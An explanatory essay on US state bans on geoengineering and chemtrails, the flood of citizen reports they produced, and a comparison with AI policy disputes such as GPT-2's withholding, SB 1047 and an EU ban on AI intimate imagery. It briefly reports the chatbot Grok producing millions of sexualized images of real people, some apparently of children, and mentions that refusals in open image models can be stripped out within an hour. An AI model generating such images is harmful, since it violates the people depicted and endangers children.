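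Two surveys give some idea of how common belief in the chemtrail theory is. In 2011, Ashley Mercer and two colleagues reported that, of 3,105 people in the United States, Canada and Britain, 2.6 percent thought it completely true that the government had a secret program to spray harmful chemicals from airplanes, and 14 percent thought it partly true. Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner used a 2016 poll of 1,000 Americans, in which about 10 percent (plus or minus about two percentage points) called the theory completely true. Another 20 to 30 percent called it somewhat true, with no clear difference between the parties. The surveys covered different countries, so they can't show how much the belief grew between them.

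### What the three states banned

Tennessee passed the first state ban in April 2024. Its law, as quoted by SRM360, prohibits releasing chemicals, substances or apparatus into the atmosphere within the state "with the express purpose of affecting temperature, weather, or the intensity of the sunlight." The law's reasoning was odd because it claimed documentation for experiments that only might happen. Xataka On's *States Are Moving to Ban Weather Modification, Enshrining Conspiracy Into Law* quotes its claim that "it is documented" that the federal government "may conduct" such experiments.

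Florida followed with SB 56, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in June 2025. Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2025-157* (2025), the enacted text, uses nearly the same wording as Tennessee's law and adds "climate" to the list of forbidden purposes. A violation is a third-degree felony, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Pilots face the same prison term but a maximum fine of $5,000. Under the old law, modifying the weather without a license was a second-degree misdemeanor, punishable by at most 60 days in jail. Florida also repealed its licensing system, so operators can no longer apply for permission.

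Louisiana's ban also dates from 2025. Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 46* (2025) adds it to the state's air pollution law without setting a separate penalty, and exempts firefighting and the spreading of seeds, fertilizers and pesticides below 1,000 feet. Louisiana Legislature's *Digest SB 46* (2025) describes an earlier version that would have let the environment department use surveillance by the Louisiana Air National Guard, but legislators dropped this provision. In 2026 they extended the ban with Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), which specifies that the forbidden means of release include "the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine." The original already covered release "by any means", so the addition only names what chemtrail believers see in the sky. Ordinary flights remain legal because airlines don't burn fuel for the purpose of changing the weather.

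All three bans cover cloud seeding, in which operators release silver iodide or a similar substance into clouds to produce a little more rain or snow. Hester and Segall (2026), in *The Case Against Blanket Bans*, object that this confuses a local practice several decades old with attempts to cool the planet. Nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on cloud seeding in 2024. Five states with active programs have proposed bans, but none of them has enacted one, so the mistake has done little harm so far. Tuquero (2025) reported that nobody had applied for a Florida license since the state began requiring one in 1957.

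The effect on research is less clear. Hester and Segall warn that many of the proposed bans could apply even to a scientist running a climate model. This doesn't seem true of the Florida and Louisiana laws, which apply only when someone releases something into the atmosphere. A scientist who releases a kilogram of dust to see how it spreads could argue that she doesn't intend to affect sunlight. But neither law exempts research, and in Florida she could face five years in prison if a court disagreed.

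Hester and Segall counted 133 bills in 38 states between 2023 and July 2026. Only the bans in these three states had become law. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* listed the same three in August, and no other state appears to have enacted a ban by December.

### Twenty thousand reports

Florida's law lets anyone who sees a suspected violation report it to the environment department, which must screen the reports and investigate those that warrant it. By early March 2026 the department had received more than 20,000 reports. None contained evidence of weather modification, according to *Florida gets over 20,000 weather modification claims* (Ritchie, 2026). A spokesperson said that many people had mistaken clouds or contrails for it. At ten minutes each, screening the reports would take one official about 3,300 hours,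 or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Anna Eskamani, a Democratic state representative, told WOKV that the money could have gone to teachers' pay or affordable housing.

Since October 2025, every public-use airport in Florida has had to file a monthly report on aircraft carrying equipment that could release substances to change the weather, or risk losing state funding. Under a Florida Department of Transportation memo, airport staff must also certify the reports. ClickOrlando (2025) examined the October and November reports and found that every answer was "No." Staff were understandably unsure what the state wanted them to look for, since the law depends on the operator's purpose, which they can't determine by inspecting the equipment.

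Louisiana received more than 400 "chemtrail" reports in the first few months. One person reported seeing an Acura logo in the sky (WBRZ, *LDEQ received hundreds of 'chemtrail' reports since summer, report shows*).

The belief has also affected policy where bans failed. Wyoming's legislature rejected a geoengineering ban by 24 votes to 38 in February 2026. Wyoming Public Media's *‘Chemtrail’ legislation ban is nixed, but cloud seeding approval moves forward* (2026) reports that a year earlier, lawmakers worried about chemtrails had ended the state's cloud seeding by aircraft and its funding for seeding from the ground. In this case, an unfounded fear restricted a practice that water managers there consider useful against drought.

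### A panic without a consensus

The state bans clearly show disproportion, since Florida created a felony for something that its own records suggest nobody there was doing. But they fit the other marks of a moral panic less well. There was no consensus, as Florida's House passed the bill by 82 votes to 28, and SRM360 reported that one Louisiana representative complained about discussing "things that I don't see and that aren't real." The belief behind the bans wasn't volatile either, because it had been around since the 1990s.

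Garland distinguishes moral panics, in which nearly all of society condemns a group with little power to answer back, from culture wars, in which large groups attack each other's values and neither gives way. The chemtrail laws look more like products of a culture war, which makes them harder to repeal because legislators can't just wait for the alarm to pass.

Some supporters also gave reasons unrelated to chemtrails. Ileana Garcia, who sponsored Florida's bill, said the state had to act because there were no federal guidelines (Checkol, 2025, *Florida Senate passes weather manipulation bill*). She was largely right about the guidelines, as Make Sunsets' dealings with federal agencies showed. People who voted for a badly designed law could therefore give a sound argument for having some law on the subject.

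### The campaigners' case for prohibition

In January 2022, Frank Biermann and other academics called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and several hundred more have since signed their open letter. They want governments to refuse public funding for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments, deny patents, refuse to deploy it if others develop it, and oppose its promotion by international institutions. They don't object to climate research in general.

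The campaign gives three main reasons. Nobody can fully know the risks to weather, farming and water before trying the technology on the whole planet. The prospect of cheap cooling could weaken efforts to cut emissions, because polluters and their lobbyists would use it as an argument for delay. And the technology would need to run for decades under fair global control, which existing international institutions can't provide. The campaign thinks the poorest countries would have the least say and might suffer the most from mistakes.

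These are serious arguments, and opponents can answer them. Hester and Segall argue that uncertainty about the risks is a reason to do more experiments, and that banning research in one place doesn't stop it elsewhere. They also see value in keeping the option open in case climate change turns out worse than expected. The two sides disagree largely about whether knowledge makes reckless use more or less likely. Experience with one small technology can't settle this, and neither view depends on believing in anything imaginary.

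Yet the campaign's proposal is broader than Florida's law. It would stop public funding and patents, which Florida left alone, and prohibit outdoor experiments of any size. So a sensible motive doesn't guarantee a narrow ban, and critics may overestimate the breadth of a ban with a foolish origin.

Make Sunsets's publicity can't have inspired the campaign, which began three months before the company's first launches and eleven months before most people heard of them. It did help later, because Mexico's announcement gave campaigners a government to cite. In the United States, the chemtrail theory was about three decades old when the company started, and Tennessee's law blamed the federal government rather than a startup. But the company probably made the bills easier to defend. The Daily Climate notes that Garcia spoke of "a lot of unauthorized activity," and DeSantis complained about people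 wanting to "inject this stuff and block the sun." Legislators could point to two men who really were doing this and selling credits for it, even if none of their balloons had flown over Florida.

### Is the fear of AI a moral panic?

The table applies the five marks to four disputes about AI, with the state bans for comparison. The entries are rough judgments.

| Case | Concern | Hostility | Consensus | Disproportion | Volatility |
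|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State geoengineering bans, 2024–26 | Strong among believers | Toward unnamed sprayers and the federal government | Low | Very high | Low |
| Withholding of GPT-2, 2019 | Brief | Mostly toward OpenAI, for exaggerating | Low | Some, in hindsight | High |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Strong among some researchers | Between supporters and opponents | Low | Disputed | Moderate |
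| EU ban on intimate imagery, 2026 | Strong | Toward the makers of the tools | High | Low | Moderate |
| Proposals after the 2026 break-ins | Strong | Toward large AI companies | Low | Too early to tell | High |

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology." It released increasingly large versions over the following months. Many researchers thought the company was frightening people to get attention. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor, titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues." In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, which cost about $50,000 in computing to train. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

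The fear was probably exaggerated, although we can't conclude that the full model was harmless from nine months in which few people had it. But the restriction was mild. OpenAI applied it only to its own product and lifted it once it had more evidence. Even if OpenAI was wrong about the danger, the restriction did little more than make other people wait.

The dispute over SB 1047 was more serious because the bill would have been legally binding. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as weapons causing mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have made them responsible for cheaply modified copies. Companies that publish open weights feared being held responsible for whatever strangers did to their models. The bill's opponents included the investment firm Andreessen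 Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in 2023 that there was "a full-blown moral panic about AI right now." The firm was not neutral, since it had a lot of money in AI startups. Supporters included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024 because he worried that a law covering only the largest models could give people a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He and the critics who spoke of panic therefore wanted quite different things for small developers.

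Other critics of AI think talk of catastrophe distracts from harm that companies are already doing. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues wrote that the harms from AI "are real and present," and cited the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. Like Andreessen, they dismissed fears of a superintelligent machine. Anyone drafting a rule therefore has to ask whether the fear of a particular harm is justified, because calling all fear of AI a panic, or all of it justified, is too crude to help.

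Fake sexual images are a good example of a documented harm. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group's definition included people in swimwear, so the total overstates the number of fake nudes, but even a small fraction of it would mean many victims. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make such images has applied since December 2, 2026.

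The reaction to these images had at least three of the five marks of a moral panic. People were alarmed and hostile to the companies and programmers responsible, and hardly anyone defended the images. But it wasn't a panic, because the harm was as real as people said. Hostility and consensus show how people feel about the conduct. Of the five marks, only disproportion helps much in judging whether a ban goes too far.

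The proposals that followed the AI break-ins of July 2026 are harder to assess. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of development. The break-ins were real, and they made one of the fears behind SB 1047 look less speculative than it had in 2024, although nobody has shown damage near the bill's $500 million threshold. The targets of a moral panic do not usually ask for rules against themselves. These companies may be sincere, but large companies can also afford rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. A drafter should check whether each proposal would also cover small developers, who had no part in the break-ins.

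### Five questions to ask of a draft

An official can't easily tell whether her voters are panicking, but she can read a bill. The cases suggest five questions.

Naming the harm in a ban lets an agency tell which violations matter. Defining the act by its effect keeps a gram of sulfur dioxide from counting as much as a million tonnes. Research needs separate treatment because a ban may otherwise stop anyone from finding out whether the fear was justified. If officials can't detect a breach, they will depend on guesses from the public, as Florida did. An expiry date or scheduled review gives legislators a chance to correct a mistake, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

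| Question | Florida's SB 56 | The EU's imagery ban |
|---|---|---|
| Is the harm named? | No; it lists changes to weather and sunlight without saying whom they would hurt | Yes; sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent |
| Does the effect define the act? | No; it depends on purpose, and any amount counts | Mostly; it depends on what the system makes and whether it has reasonable safeguards |
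| Is research separate? | No | Partly; the AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for research |
| Can officials detect a breach? | Rarely from the ground; an operator's advertising might reveal it | Often for a public app, by testing it; rarely for a private copy |
| Does it expire or get reviewed? | No | The Commission must review the list of banned practices every year |

Florida's law does badly on all five. The European ban does much better, but it could cause trouble for small developers in two ways. Its research exemption may not protect someone who tests whether a commercial image model will make illegal pictures, because making them can itself be a crime. Britain moved in late 2025 to let authorized testers run such tests, because developers otherwise could not safely check their own models.

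The requirement for reasonable safeguards is also hard to apply to open-weight models. A small developer might publish an image model that refuses to make nudes, and a stranger might remove the refusals within an hour. The rule would prohibit most open image models if officials counted a safeguard as reasonable only when nobody could remove it. But if they accepted any safeguard, a developer could add a token one and ignore the result. Requiring developers not to train a model on both sexual images and pictures of children might be a workable compromise, though it would make some harmless models worse.

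### What a crude ban can still do

Hester and Segall propose a permit law for Texas that would meet most of the test's criteria. A state agency would set how much material can be released into the stratosphere without a permit. Applicants would have to assess the risks, carry insurance and give the public at least 60 days' notice and a hearing. Violators could be fined up to $50,000 a day. The draft has no expiry date, but the agency would have to report to the legislature every year.

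The draft bill would probably also let Make Sunsets carry on. It doesn't set the release amount above which its rules apply, but all of the company's launches together fall well below the limit Parson and Keith suggested, which Hester and Segall mention. The paper says the bill prohibits commercial activity without a permit, but the draft defines solar radiation management as a release above the chosen amount and has no separate rule for companies. Florida's cruder law covers even a single balloon, and a prosecutor there wouldn't need to measure anything because the company advertises its purpose.

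Florida's law may be useful even though the balloons do no measurable harm, because it gives investors a clear answer about the company's legal position there, which federal law leaves uncertain. There is no sign that the law has deterred anyone, since nobody seems to have planned a launch in Florida. Mexico offers better evidence of deterrence, since even its rough announcement drove the company away.

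Florida's government had supported the ban, but after looking at more than 20,000 sightings from the state's reporting system, it said that it had no evidence of weather modification. The system's sponsors may not have expected that result. Believers may take it more seriously from DeSantis's own officials than from a university, although Corey Simma, a television meteorologist, told WOKV that many minds wouldn't change.

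A crude demand for a ban can also lead lawmakers to draft a better rule. In August 2026, Rainmaker Technology Corporation tested cloud seeding by drone near Homer, Alaska, and produced a hundredth of an inch of rain. State officials had approved the test, but local officials said nobody had told them. KBBI's *After cloud-seeding near Homer, borough assembly seeks regulations* (2026) reports that the borough assembly then asked the state to ban weather modification or at least regulate it. The mayor said he wasn't afraid of cloud seeding but objected that he'd had no chance to speak for his constituents. A state representative drafted a bill that would require operators to notify local people. By November, the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) described Alaskans as pulling back from bans and returning to close oversight.
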